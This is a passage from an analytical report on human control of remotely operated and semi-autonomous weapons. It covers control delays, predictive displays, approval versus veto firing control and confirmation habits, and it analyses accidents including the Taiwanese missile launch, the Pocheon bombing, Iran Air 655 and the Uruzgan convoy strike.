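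Thirtyacre points out that the one-way delay, *t*, counts three times when the target is moving. If the target is a parked truck, the old picture is still correct, and the operator waits 2*t* to see the result of a command, because the command takes *t* to reach the aircraft and the picture takes *t* to come back. If the target changes direction, the picture showing the turn must first reach the operator, which takes another *t*. With *t* at 0.9 seconds, the three delays add up to 2.7 seconds from the turn until the operator sees whether the correction worked, plus the time the operator and the aircraft need to respond.

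### How lag slows pointing

Pointing follows a well-tested rule called Fitts' law, after the American psychologist Paul Fitts, who published it in 1954. The time needed grows with the difficulty of the movement, which depends on the distance to the target, *A*, and the target's width, *W*:

difficulty = log₂(*A*/*W* + 1)

The unit is the bit. When the target is small compared with the distance, halving its width or doubling the distance adds about one bit.

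MacKenzie and Ware tested what lag does to this rule. Eight people used a mouse to move a cursor onto targets of various widths and distances, while the software delayed the cursor by 8, 25, 75 or 225 ms. The average time per target rose from 0.91 seconds at the shortest lag to 1.49 at the longest, an increase of 64%. Errors rose from 3.6% to 11.3%. At 75 ms the slowdown was already easy to measure, though it was small. The formula that best fitted the results was:

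time = 230 + (169 + 1.03 × lag) × difficulty, with time and lag in milliseconds

Lag adds more time to aiming when the target is harder to hit, because people aim through a series of smaller and smaller corrections and have to see the result of each one before making the next. A harder target needs more corrections, so the person waits more often.

Moving a crosshair 300 pixels across the earlier 640-pixel image has a difficulty of 6.7 bits if the target is a man three pixels wide and 3.4 bits if it is a minibus 31 pixels long.

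| Target | No lag | 200 ms lag | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minibus | 0.8 s | 1.5 s | 0.7 s |
| Man | 1.4 s | 2.7 s | 1.4 s |

The same lag adds twice as much time when the target is the man. The formula assumes a stationary target, but he would walk nearly 4 m in those 2.7 seconds, so the real task is harder.

The formula's coefficients hold up reasonably well. For targets of average difficulty, it gives about 0.9 seconds at the shortest lag and 1.6 at the longest, close to the measured averages. One worked example in the paper is wrong, giving 5.9 seconds for a lag of 500 ms and a difficulty of 7 bits when the formula gives about 5.0. The evidence for multiplying lag by difficulty is also weaker than it may seem, since a version that added a fixed amount of time for lag explained 90% of the variation, compared with 94% for this one. But Ware and Balakrishnan, in *Reaching for objects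 in VR displays*, found the multiplying effect again when people reached for objects in virtual reality. Lag in tracking the hand was critical in their experiments, while lag in tracking the head mattered relatively little.

### The delay at which performance breaks down

No single threshold applies to every task. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had ten people steer a simulated robot along a route by joystick, with commands delayed by 0 to 500 ms in steps of 100. Speed and accuracy first fell significantly between 200 and 300 ms. Scalp electrodes showed signs of greater mental effort earlier, between 100 and 200 ms, so the participants were apparently working harder before their steering got worse. The brain signals levelled off at about 400 ms, which the researchers suggest as the maximum allowable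 delay. That seems high, given that steering had already deteriorated by 300 ms.

Delay harms performance more on faster tasks. In *ExtremControl*, adding delay cut the share of ping-pong balls the robot returned from 80% to 20%, and the time an operator could keep a ball balanced from 7.3 seconds to 1.5. Stacking cubes only took longer, going from 7.6 seconds to 10.1. With only ten trials per task, the percentages are rough, but the difference in delay's effect between hitting a moving ball and moving a stationary cube is large. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* reports that when the robot lags, operators overshoot, stop to wait for the picture, and then correct in the reverse direction. Below about 100 ms, further cuts in delay brought little improvement.

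Frank, Casali and Wierwille (1988) found that a 170 ms delay significantly impaired drivers in a simulator. Lane and colleagues (2002) found no loss of performance in a three-dimensional tracking task until the delay passed one second, but participants took longer on a task that required careful positioning when the delay was half a second.

Training does not cancel the effect. Thirtyacre put experienced fighter pilots into simulated one-against-one dogfights and delayed the aircraft's response by up to 1.25 seconds. The pilots had years of practice at predicting an opponent's next move. The score measured the aircraft's position relative to the opponent and excluded weapons. Average scores fell by more than 70%, from 0.539 with no delay to 0.133 with the longest delay in fights that began at high speed, and from 0.659 to 0.189 in low-speed fights.

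A variable delay should be worse than a constant one, because an operator can learn to allow for a constant lag, but the evidence is mixed. Lane and colleagues suggested that a short variable lag could do more harm than a longer fixed one, and operators facing unpredictable delay tend to repeat commands and over-steer because they are unsure whether the first command got through. But in *Robust Immersive Bilateral Teleoperation of Beyond-Human-Scale Systems with Enhanced Transparency*, errors were larger and tasks took longer with a fixed delay than with a randomly varying one. That experiment tested whether one machine's control system stayed stable, so it is weak evidence about how people cope in general.

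### Moving and then waiting

Once the delay passes about a second, most operators stop steering continuously. They make a small movement, wait to see what it did, then make the next. *Model Following Control Strategies and Human Interface Techniques* (Hall, 2004), a dissertation on remotely controlled spacecraft and underwater vehicles, describes this "move and wait" habit as a common result of delay.

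The habit of waiting to see the result of each correction before making the next grew out of work on the seabed, where it is sensible because a valve stays where it is. With a round trip of 1.8 seconds, however, five corrections take at least 9 seconds, in which a walking person covers nearly 13 m. An operator can't follow a moving target this way, so the machine has to do the fine tracking.

Draper, Reising and Taylor (2006) write in *Unmanned Military Vehicles*, chapters from a NATO research group's report, that delays can rule out manual control of a vehicle's fastest movements, which leaves the operator dependent on automatic functions. The delay on a long link therefore pushes a weapon towards more automation, even where nobody intended to reduce the operator's role.

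### Predictive displays and their blind spot

A predictive display lets the operator steer without waiting for the delayed video. The computer at the operator's station uses a record of every command sent and a model of how the vehicle responds to calculate where the vehicle is now, and draws it there, usually as an outline over the old video. The operator steers the outline, and the real vehicle follows a moment later. If the model does not account for something, such as a gust of wind or a damaged propeller, the outline will be wrong, and the operator will not see the error until the delayed video arrives.

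Hall's version addresses that weakness by combining a display of the commands at the operator's station with a controller on the vehicle that makes it behave like a chosen model. The vehicle corrects for disturbances itself, and the operator can trust the display because the vehicle follows it.

Neither version can show a bystander who has just stepped out of a doorway. The computer can calculate the vehicle's position from the commands sent to it, but it has no such information about the bystander, who appears only when the delayed video arrives. Software can extrapolate the movement of a person already in view by assuming constant speed and direction. If a walker stops, a 1.8-second extrapolation is off by 2.5 m, and if the walker turns round, by 5 m.

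In Thirtyacre's terms, a predictive display removes the last of the three delays, because the operator no longer has to wait for a picture of the vehicle's response. The operator still sees the target one delay late, and the command still takes one delay to arrive. These remaining delays matter little when driving around rocks, which do not move, but they matter more when checking whether anyone has walked into the target area. A smooth outline that responds instantly to the stick may even make the whole picture feel live, although everything around the outline is delayed.

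### Time to impact and the last chance to abort

Control delay and flight time, the time a weapon takes to reach its target, affect the operator differently. Control delay makes the operator act on an old picture, while flight time lets the scene change after a decision that may have been correct when the operator made it. A walking person covers 28 m during a 20-second flight, however short the control delay. If the weapon still accepts commands during the flight, the crew can use that time to keep watching and change its mind.

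A machine-gun bullet reaches a target a kilometre away within about two seconds, and nobody can recall it. An operator with a working link to a missile or attack drone can often divert it, but only if the reason to do so arises early enough before impact. The time needed is the sum of the age of the picture, the time the operator takes to notice and decide, the time the command takes to arrive, and the time the weapon takes to swing clear.

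Suppose the operator takes 2 seconds to respond and the weapon needs 1 second to turn away. With a satellite link of 0.9 seconds each way, the total delay is 4.8 seconds, so anything that happens less than 4.8 seconds before impact comes too late to stop the strike. With a local link of 0.1 seconds each way, the total is 3.2 seconds. The faster link saves only 1.6 seconds because the operator and the weapon still take 3 seconds.

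In the truck example, the minibus entered the 105 m view about 3.75 seconds before impact. On these assumptions, the crew with the local link could divert the missile with half a second to spare. The satellite crew would see the minibus less than three seconds before impact, which is too late to divert the missile however alert the crew was.

A diverted weapon also needs a safe place to land. That is easy to find in open fields, but in a town the empty ground nearby may be a street that the camera has not shown, so the crew may need to choose a place before firing. Some designs, such as the older Switchblades, end the operator's control even earlier. Under veto control, a delayed link also shortens any fixed time the operator has to refuse, because the request arrives late and the refusal has to travel back.

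### When the link fails and the weapon carries on

Draper and colleagues note that an operator who loses the link can no longer recognise an unexpected situation or react to one. Designers must therefore decide beforehand whether the weapon should abort or continue, and many drones in Ukraine now continue.

Pavlov and Hunder's *Ukrainian drone pilots look to AI for battlefield edge* (Reuters, 2025) describes how a pilot with the call sign Mex hit what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 km away. He said the strike would have been impossible without software that guides the drone to its target. Drones like his lock onto the image of a target in their own camera and can keep flying towards it after losing contact with the pilot. The newsletter Trench Art reports that this capability spread widely among small drones in 2025 and reached longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026.

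Ukraine's stated rule is that a person must make any decision to strike. In August 2026 HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* relayed an account by Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment. The operator identifies the target by eye, selects and marks it, and the software takes over tracking. Operators often lose the signal shortly before impact. One type of drone can lose it without enemy action, because a steep dive points its antenna away from the satellite.

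A drone's view of its target improves as it approaches, so the operator gets the best evidence in the last seconds of flight, when the link is most often lost. Mex told Reuters that he could place his mark 2 or 3 km from a car and the software would adjust to it. If his camera took in 20 degrees across 640 pixels, a car 3 km away would be less than three pixels long. By Johnson's table, that is enough to detect the car but not to recognise it, which takes eight pixels. The car would not fill eight pixels until the drone was about 1 km away. If the link failed before then, the pilot would have committed the drone without ever getting a recognisable view of the target from its camera.

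The pilot may have had a better view from another drone. *Ukraine's AI Drones Hunt the Enemy*, published by the Center for European Policy Analysis, describes a reconnaissance drone finding the vehicle before the strike drone takes off, and other drones checking the result. This answers the objection about recognition fairly well, but does less to keep the pilot's judgement current. At 100 km an hour, a drone takes 70 to 110 seconds to fly 2 or 3 km, so if the pilot loses the link soon after marking a target, the judgement will be more than a minute old at impact. A person on foot could walk 100 m towards the target in that time. The 1.8-second delay of a satellite link is small by comparison.

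The software can also lock onto the wrong object. Heorhii Volkov, the commander of the unit that CEPA describes, said that trees confuse it and that it sometimes mistakes glinting puddles for vehicles, so operators have to double-check its locks. They can't do that after the link drops, because they no longer have a picture.

In the cases so far, a person chose a particular vehicle and the machine finished the attack. Other drones receive only a description of a target. Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* quotes a Ukrainian specialist, Beskrestnov, who explains that an operator can tell such a drone to fly in a given direction and attack the first warehouse that matches a sample. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports that Ukrainian investigators found readable object-recognition software in the wreckage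 of one Russian drone. It is possible that no one has ever seen the particular place or people such a drone hits, in which case there is no earlier judgement of the target to become outdated when the link is lost.

When the video stops early, pilots who do choose the target also lose the chance to learn from a mistake. The last image they see is the one that persuaded them to mark the target, and unless another drone films the strike, they have no way to see whether they misread it.

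## Triggers, approvals, vetoes and limits on fire

Once a missile or drone is close to its target, the operator may have only seconds to correct a mistake, or may have no working link to the weapon. Most safeguards against a wrong shot therefore have to come earlier, between selecting a target and firing. Each one takes time, so designers have to decide which are worth the delay.

### From selecting a target to firing

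The firing sequence differs from weapon to weapon but usually has the same parts. The operator selects a target, for example by placing a crosshair or a box on it. Arming the weapon then enables the trigger. The operator may also have to confirm the target, and the trigger may sit under a cover. On some weapons, such as the MQ-9 drone, two people share these steps.

| Step | Error it guards against | Error it lets through |
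|---|---|---|
| Arming | A touch on the trigger when nobody intends to fire | Firing at the wrong target |
| Confirmation | Firing at a different object from the one the operator chose | A wrong belief about what the object is |
| Guarded trigger | A knock or a stray finger | A deliberate press at the wrong moment |
| Two people | One person's slip or misjudgement | A mistake that both people share |

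The US Department of Defense's *Human Engineering Design Criteria for Military Systems, Equipment and Facilities* (1992) required a recess or cover for controls wherever preventing accidental operation was essential. It also required a click, a snap or a light so that the operator would know a control had worked.

Arming the weapon, lifting a cover and confirming the shot all test whether the operator means to fire, but they don't reveal that the operator has mistaken a shovel for a rifle. A second person can catch that mistake, but only by examining the picture independently instead of accepting the first person's description of it.

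### Slips and mode errors

A slip is a wrong action by someone with the right intention, such as pressing the button beside the correct one. In a mode error, the person does what would be right if the system were in a different state. A cover over the button helps prevent slips but not mode errors, because a person making a mode error lifts the cover on purpose.

On 1 July 2016 a sailor on a Taiwanese corvette docked at Kaohsiung launched a live anti-ship missile during what was meant to be a simulated test. The missile flew for about two minutes, searched for a target by itself and tore through a fishing boat, killing the captain and injuring three other people. According to court findings reported by the Taiwanese news site Liberty Times Net, the crew should have connected only two of the ship's four missiles to the firing system, because only two had the equipment that makes a test safe.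 The weapons officer handed over four connectors, and the crew fitted them all. The supervisor, Chen Ming-hsiu, did not notice that the control system was in combat mode instead of training mode. He then left the room for five to seven minutes. Petty Officer Kao Chia-chun, alone at the console, worked through the launch procedure and pressed the button for the third missile.

The weapon had several of the safeguards in the table, and they failed one after another. The connectors should have kept the live missiles out of the test, and the supervisor should have provided a second check.

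According to the Taipei Times (2016), the defence ministry said that Kao hit the launch button by accident, which would be a slip. The court, however, found that he pressed it without noticing that two missiles were live, which is a mode error. A better cover might have prevented a slip, but preventing a mode error would take a display that shows the mode clearly, or a test set-up that cannot send a launch signal to a live missile. The ministry said it would redesign the system to prevent accidental launches. It also blamed ambiguous orders and a tight schedule, since the ship was due to leave on patrol straight after the drill.

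### Why repeated confirmations become automatic

A confirmation works only if the operator considers the answer each time. Suppose an operator handles 20 requests a day and one in 200 is wrong. A wrong request then comes once every ten days on average, and "yes" is the right answer to all the others, whether or not the operator reads them carefully. The operator learns to confirm without reading, as most people do when a computer asks whether they want to delete a file. If a second identical message is added, the operator will mostly confirm that automatically too.

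Extra checks also help less than multiplying their error rates would suggest. If three independent checks each miss one error in ten, only one error in a thousand gets past all three. If all three rely on the same wrong information, nearly one in ten may get through, as with a single check.

In March 2025 two South Korean fighter jets dropped eight bombs on a civilian area in Pocheon, outside the training range they were meant to hit. The city estimated that 52 people were injured, 38 of them civilians (The Korea Times, *Two Air Force unit commanders additionally booked over accidental jet bombing*, 2025). The pilots were in their cockpits, so this was not tele-operation, but the error began with a wrong coordinate typed into a computer. One pilot read the coordinates aloud while the other typed them, and investigators could not tell whether the first had misread them or the second had misheard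 (The Korea Times, 2025).

Asia Business Daily, in *Air Force*, set out how the error survived three checks:

- The pilots did not verify the entry after typing it.
- After take-off, the lead pilot checked again and did not notice the error.
- Near the target, the lead pilot sensed that the ground looked different from earlier training, but trusted the flight data. He did not properly carry out the visual check, because he was trying to drop the bombs at the scheduled time.

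The second jet had the correct coordinates because a device had failed to save the data and its pilot had retyped them by hand. He was concentrating on holding formation and releasing his bombs at the same moment as the leader, so he did not notice the discrepancy either. By the Air Force's account, the pilots skipped or rushed the checks, which is different from answering them by reflex. But the case shows that three checks can add little when the people making them trust the same entry or follow the same leader.

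Afterwards the Air Force added a step in which the pilots compare coordinates before the final approach, and assigned a ground controller to verify them. Comparing two separately held sets of coordinates is a better safeguard than having one pilot recheck the same set.

### Game-style controllers and shared control stations

Many sailors and soldiers already know how to use a video-game controller, and its buttons are easy to find by touch. Osga, McWilliams and colleagues (2013), in *Unmanned Surface Vehicle Human-Computer Interface for Amphibious Operations*, tested one with US Navy sailors who steered simulated unmanned boats. In the old design, a sailor who saw an obstacle on the video had to look down at another screen and click through several menus. The new design let the sailor steer with a thumb while watching the video. Sailors controlling two boats responded correctly to 50% of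 collision threats with the old design and 84% with the new one. About 15 minutes of training was usually enough.

The new design also rearranged the video and drew map information over it, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from the controller. Only six sailors used the old design and eight used the new one, and none fired a weapon.

The problems the researchers fixed are more directly relevant to triggers. Some sailors put a boat into reverse by accident, so the team moved reverse from the joystick to a menu. Others turned the camera to one side, forgot to turn it back, and lost track of where it was pointing. The team added an icon showing the camera's direction and a button that returned it to the centre. Pushing the joystick originally put the boat under manual control and left it there. The team changed this so that releasing the stick returned the boat to its previous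 mode, and sailors could not lose track of the mode after an emergency.

The Navy's software was a shared control station for land, sea and air vehicles. A shared station can spare operators from learning a new layout for each machine, but it also makes small differences between machines more dangerous, because an operator who expects the same button to do the same thing will press it without looking. The US military's common human-engineering standard provides general design criteria for systems, equipment and facilities (Department of Defense, 2019), but common criteria for the size or feel of a control do not by themselves give it the same function on every weapon.

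### How approval control and veto control fail

Approval control requires a person's consent before a weapon fires, while veto control lets it fire unless a person objects within a set time. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan call these "management by consent" and "management by exception" in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, and note that the Patriot air-defence missile has a mode of each kind.

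Safety engineers also classify software by how much control it has. In the categories Whitford presents in a tutorial, software that acts but leaves time for an independent safety mechanism to intervene has more control than software that needs a separate "control entity" to complete its commands. The first category resembles a veto and the second an approval, but only loosely, since the safety mechanism could be another machine.

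Approval control fails when people approve proposals they have not understood. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, 30 pilots flew eight descents while following instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a conflict, either within the instruction or in how the aircraft's automation carried it out. The pilots often missed the conflict, especially under time pressure, and let the automation go ahead. They were most likely to miss it when the automation did more than they expected. A weapon operator could make the same error by approving a strike on a truck without noticing that the plan uses two missiles or includes a flight path over houses.

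Veto control gives the operator a different problem, which is deciding when to intervene. Dekker and Woods (1999) studied this problem in air traffic control in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*. They gave working controllers, pilots and dispatchers imagined future incidents in which aircraft chose their own routes and the controller stepped in only for exceptions. Early intervention was hard to justify because there was little evidence yet that anything was wrong, but waiting meant taking over a situation that was already getting worse. Software that flagged exceptions did not solve the problem, because it typically flagged them too early or too late. Dekker and Woods also cite a 1976 report on steel plants, where supervisors who were unsure how their actions would interact with the automatic controls often left faults to grow.

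A weapon operator with ten seconds to veto an attack rarely has enough evidence to overrule the machine after two seconds, and has no time left to look for more after nine.

### A ten-second window

Suppose a system proposes 100 targets, one at a time, and gives the operator 10 seconds to check each one. Half of the checks take 6 seconds and half take 14. The average is 10 seconds, so the window might look long enough. But the operator finishes only 50 checks in time and is still looking at each of the other 50 targets when its window closes. Under veto control the weapon fires at all 50 of those targets without a completed review, while under approval control it fires at none of them.

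The consequences depend on what those 50 targets are. Suppose 90 of the 100 are real threats, 10 are harmless, and a finished check is always correct. Unclear cases take longer, so suppose also that 8 of the 10 harmless targets are in the slow half.

| Result | Veto control | Approval control |
|---|---|---|
| Threats fired at | 90 | 48 |
| Threats not fired at | 0 | 42 |
| Harmless targets fired at | 8 | 0 |

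Here veto control stops 42 more threats and hits 8 more harmless targets. It is the better choice only if hitting a harmless target is less than about five times as bad as letting a threat through (42 ÷ 8 = 5.25).

Veto control is usually better against incoming missiles. If 49 of the 50 slow cases are real missiles, approval control is better only if hitting the one harmless object is more than 49 times as bad as letting a missile through. It may well be that bad when the harmless object is an airliner and the missile is heading for an empty field.

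The comparison between veto and approval control is very different for a person in a crowd. If the crew is too slow to decide in 50 cases, and 40 of those people are bystanders and 10 are armed, veto control is better only if killing a bystander is less than a quarter as bad as letting an armed person go. The crew can also often keep watching someone it has not fired at, so failing to approve a shot in time may only delay it.

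The length of the time window matters as much as the type of control. With 15 seconds, the operator finishes every check, and approval and veto control give the same result. With 5 seconds, the operator finishes no checks, so the weapon fires at everything under veto control and at nothing under approval control.

Operators can erase the difference between approval and veto control. An operator who says yes whenever time is about to run out makes approval control produce the same shots as veto control, while one who always says no at that point turns veto control into approval control. A commander who complains only about missed targets therefore pushes crews towards saying yes at the last moment, whatever the software's default.

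### Limits built into the weapon

Some protections work without anyone deciding at the moment of firing. The weapon's software or hardware refuses certain shots in advance.

Permitted arcs stop a gun from firing in certain directions, such as towards a neighbouring friendly post. They can't protect anyone inside the arc. An arc fixed relative to the vehicle turns with it, so a 30-degree turn moves the arc's edge by about 260 m at a distance of 500 m, which may put the friendly post inside the arc.

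No-fire zones protect fixed places, such as a hospital or a village, but not people who move around. They might have helped at Pocheon, where a wrong entry changed a latitude figure from 05 to 00. If the figures are minutes of latitude, the error moved the aim point by about 9 km. Software that compared the target with the boundary of the training range could have flagged the error at once, even if the crew was rushing to meet a scheduled time.

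Stop controls can abort a weapon in flight or halt a series of shots, but only if someone realises that there is something to stop. The Taiwanese missile was in the air for about two minutes, many times the three to five seconds an abort took in the earlier example of the truck and the minibus. But Liberty Times Net reported that the navy fits its self-destruct device only for formal military exercises, and this was not one.

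Rate limits cap the number of shots or engagements in a given time. If a gun fires ten rounds a second and its operator takes two seconds to react to a mistake, it fires 20 rounds before it stops. A limit of five rounds per burst would reduce that to five rounds. Under veto control, a limit of one engagement every 14 seconds, with the veto window lengthened to match, would give the operator in the ten-second example time to finish every check.

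All of these limits depend on what the designers or the crew entered beforehand. In *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), 12 people each supervised four simulated drones through a series of strikes. The software enabled the "arm" button only when a drone was over its target at the right time, and the "fire" button only when the drone was also armed. Headquarters sometimes cancelled a target with a red message and a sound. Participants still destroyed cancelled targets eight times out of roughly 60 opportunities, and seven of the eight were in the busier of the two sessions. The software allowed these strikes because the drone was in the right place at the right time, even though the order had changed.

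The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007) warns that a weapon without direct human control could strike a target that is no longer hostile, whereas a person could have recognised the change. In Mitchell and colleagues' study, however, participants sometimes fired even after being told of the change.

Operators come to rely on limits because limits are usually right. After weeks of seeing a button light up only when a shot is allowed, they start to treat a lit button as evidence that the shot is correct. Osga and colleagues saw a related habit in two sailors, who noticed an obstacle on the video but did not steer away, because the radar did not show it. The briefing had warned all the sailors that the radar on one boat was unreliable. In the final design, sailors avoided every obstacle that the radar also detected, but only half of those it missed.

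Training modes encourage the same reliance, because a sailor who has pressed a launch button many times in simulation has learned that pressing it does no harm.

### The case for veto control and fewer steps

A missile travelling at 680 m a second, about twice the speed of sound, covers 20 km in 29 seconds. If a ship's defenders need 9 seconds to track it and their interceptor needs 10 seconds to reach it, about 10 seconds remain for a decision. The attacker chooses how many missiles to send. If ten arrive together, a person who needs at least 6 seconds to check each one can finish checking only one. Approval control, under which nobody may fire without a person's approval, would leave the other nine unanswered and so would not protect the people on the ship.

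Extra steps can be just as harmful. If each confirmation takes 1.5 seconds, two of them lengthen a 6-second check to 9 seconds, which fits within a ten-second window. A third brings the total to 10.5 seconds, so under approval control the weapon does not fire in time. Cummings and colleagues also list mental overload, biased judgement and inconsistency among the problems of too little automation, so slow human control is not necessarily careful.

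In an experiment, Mitchell and colleagues compared four versions of their software. In three of them, participants armed and fired the weapons themselves. In the fourth, the software did both unless the participant vetoed the action, for which they had up to 30 seconds. With the veto version, drones spent the least time waiting for the participant's attention, and observers rated participants as having a better understanding of the current situation.

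The results on wrongly destroyed targets are less clear. According to the report's summary, the veto version had more of them, but the analysis found no significant difference between versions. Participants who did everything by hand also made more of these errors than those in the middle two versions. Only three people used each version, and no version used approval control. The experiment therefore shows that a veto can save time compared with doing everything by hand, but not that a veto is better than requiring a single press to approve.

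One reply to the self-defence argument is that it applies only when the threat is fast, nearly all the objects in view are threats, and a miss is deadly. Those conditions rarely hold for the people a drone crew watches, so the argument supports a veto mode for incoming missiles but not for people on a road. A weapon that can engage both needs a clear mode display, as the Taiwanese launch illustrates.

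An extra step that asks the same person the same question again takes time and catches few errors, so removing it loses almost nothing. A step that brings in new information, such as a second set of coordinates or a message that headquarters has cancelled the target, justifies a longer delay. Designers can also make stopping quicker than starting. On Osga and colleagues' boats, any push of the joystick gave the sailor control at once, while reverse required a deliberate choice from a menu.

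A commander can also make the check before an attack, by confirming that no friendly or civilian aircraft are in a certain part of the sky and then authorising the system to fire at anything fast that comes from there. This lets the commander make one careful decision with minutes to spare instead of ten hurried ones. But an airliner can enter that part of the sky five minutes later, so the authorisation has to expire, and someone has to be free to withdraw it sooner.

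## How crews misread what they see

A crew with a sharp picture, a working link and plenty of time can still fire at the wrong people if it decides too early what it is looking at. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek or interpret evidence so that it fits what one already believes. Scenario fulfilment is a form of this bias that builds up as events unfold. People expect a familiar story, such as an attack, and fit each new event into it, sometimes perceiving or remembering things that never happened.

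Automation bias starts with what a machine reports or does not report, while confirmation bias comes from people's own expectations and can mislead them even when the machine is right. The two can reinforce each other, because a wrong label from the machine can create a wrong expectation.

A crew that has heard a credible warning of an ambush should need less further evidence to believe in one, but it makes a mistake if it counts neutral behaviour as support for the warning. Suppose a crew has good reason to put the chance that a group is hostile at one in two, or odds of 1 to 1. It then watches the group stop, change direction, pray, regroup and load a vehicle. If ordinary travellers do each of these things as often as fighters do, the odds should stay at 1 to 1. If the crew treats each one as twice as common among fighters, the odds double five times, to 32 to 1, and the crew becomes 97%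 sure that the group is hostile without having learned anything about whether it is. Hours of further video could make the crew surer still.

### Iran Air Flight 655, July 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship had Aegis, a system that links radar, computers and missiles. The crew was in a gun battle with Iranian boats when the Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared. The flight lasted seven minutes. The ship recorded its radar data and many of the operators' button presses on magnetic tape. Rear Admiral Fogarty, who led the official inquiry, compared the tapes with what the crew remembered in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

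The crew first misidentified the aircraft. Aircraft transponders answer radio queries with codes, including Mode II codes, used only by military aircraft, and Mode III codes, used by both military and civilian aircraft. The airliner sent a Mode III code from take-off until the missiles struck. About three minutes into the flight, however, the sailor in charge of identification saw a Mode II code that the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14 fighters, and he announced a possible F-14 over the internal voice net. His equipment read codes only from a set distance, which he had to adjust by hand as the target moved. After selecting the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, he did not adjust the distance for almost 90 seconds, so he was still reading codes from around the airfield, where a military aircraft on the ground could have answered. The ship's main computer never attached a Mode II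 code to the airliner.

A shipmate then put the label "F-14" beside the aircraft's symbol on the large screens in front of the captain and his advisers. The same screens drew the air corridor as a single line, although it was 20 nautical miles wide. The airliner was well inside the corridor, about three nautical miles from the centre, but the captain took that distance as a sign of hostility because earlier airliners had kept closer to it. He also took the airliner's silence as a hostile sign. The ship was broadcasting warnings on distress frequencies, and the pilot, busy with take-off and air traffic control, was probably not listening to them. The crew had little idea how an airliner would normally respond. Of the 150 challenges that American ships in the Gulf issued in the previous month, only two went to airliners.

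Altitude was harder to follow because the large screens showed position, course and speed but not live altitude. Each operator had it on a small readout, in a list with the track number, speed, bearing and range. To tell whether an aircraft was climbing, the operator had to remember an earlier figure and compare it with the current one. The tapes show a steady climb to 13,500 feet, but several of the crew remembered something else.

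| Distance from the ship | Altitude on the tapes | Altitude a crew member remembered |
|---|---|---|
| 25 miles | 8,400 ft | 12,000 ft |
| 15 miles | 11,000 ft | 7,700 ft |
| 10 miles | 12,950 ft | 7,800 ft |

The same man supplied the highest and lowest altitudes, which together made a climbing aircraft appear to be diving. Another man also remembered 7,800 feet. Fogarty traced that number to the aircraft's fall towards the sea, when it passed through that height 33 seconds after a missile hit it.

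Hindsight may have influenced these memories, but the captain did hear of a descent before he fired. When the aircraft was about 15 miles away, the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who relayed data about it, began to report that it was losing height. He repeated this in every gap on the voice net and ended up shouting. The officer who advised the captain on air defence passed the reports on without looking at the readout in front of him, which would have shown that the aircraft was climbing. The captain was concentrating on the gunboats. Twenty to thirty seconds after the first report of a descent, he decided to fire.

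Why the coordinator reported a descent is still uncertain. Fogarty suggests that he called out distances that others took for altitudes, or swapped the two numbers on his readout. The numbers would have been easy to confuse, since the airliner was at about 12,000 feet when it was 12 miles away, and the distance was falling. *The Vicennes incident*, a Naval Postgraduate School paper written more than five years later, explores another explanation, that the crew mixed up track numbers. The airliner was briefly track 4474 before its number changed to 4131, and 4474 later belonged to a distant aircraft flying at 448 knots. Two crew members remembered the airliner flying at 445 or 450 knots, when its speed was about 380. The match may be a coincidence, but an operator who called up the old number would have read correct data for the distant aircraft instead.

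The Navy sent a psychiatrist and a physiologist to help the inquiry, and they proposed scenario fulfilment as an explanation, meaning that people certain a fighter was attacking could reject data that did not fit. This fits either mix-up. A slip could have produced the wrong number, and the expectation of an attack would explain why nobody checked it.

The crew built their situational awareness in reverse order, first taking the aircraft for an F-14, then predicting an attack, and only then perceiving a descent. Their error was not automation bias, because the computer had the aircraft's altitude and transponder code right. Fogarty concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the system alone, and *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) treats the Navy's way of using Aegis as a bias towards the human.

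The frigate USS Sides, 18 miles away, had the same aircraft on radar. Its captain judged it harmless from its course, its lack of radar emissions, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, and past experience. Two of his crew recalled identifying it as an airliner taking pilgrims to Mecca. The comparison is suggestive but imperfect, because the Sides was not in the gun battle and the aircraft was not flying towards it.

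Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider showing altitude on the large screens and making the code reader follow the selected aircraft automatically. Drawing the corridor at its true width would also have helped. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes a Navy research programme prompted by the shootdown. In the programme's simulations, experienced teams mixed up track numbers and remembered climbing aircraft as descending, so these errors can happen outside a real battle. The researchers designed a display with an arrow for climbing or descending, a picture of each aircraft's path, and a list of the evidence for and against its current identification.

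Eight expert teams then tried an earlier version of this display, each running two scenarios with it and two without. With the display, they picked out more of the important aircraft in the early and middle parts of a scenario, took more of the defensive actions the rules required, and spent less time asking each other for basic data. The researchers could not test the display's parts separately, and they did not report how often teams mistakenly fired on neutral aircraft. The experiment supports the general design but does not show that an arrow would have saved the airliner.

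### The Uruzgan convoy, February 2010

On 21 February 2010 American helicopters attacked three vehicles carrying 30 civilians in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). The US military counted 15 or 16 dead and survivors counted 23, according to Swanson, who writes for a campaign site opposed to war. A Predator drone crew in Nevada had followed the vehicles for a special forces team on the ground, which had intelligence that an attack was coming.

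CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US Navy, reports that the vehicles at first drove towards the team, then changed direction several times over the next three and a half hours, stopped so that the passengers could pray, and ended up about 12 km away. These movements should have counted against an attack. But according to Stars and Stripes' *Report faults drone crews in attack that killed Afghan civilians*, the special forces had taken the convoy for a Taliban unit trying to get round their flank. Under that belief, a vehicle driving away was as threatening as one driving closer, so watching the convoy's movements couldn't test whether the belief was true.

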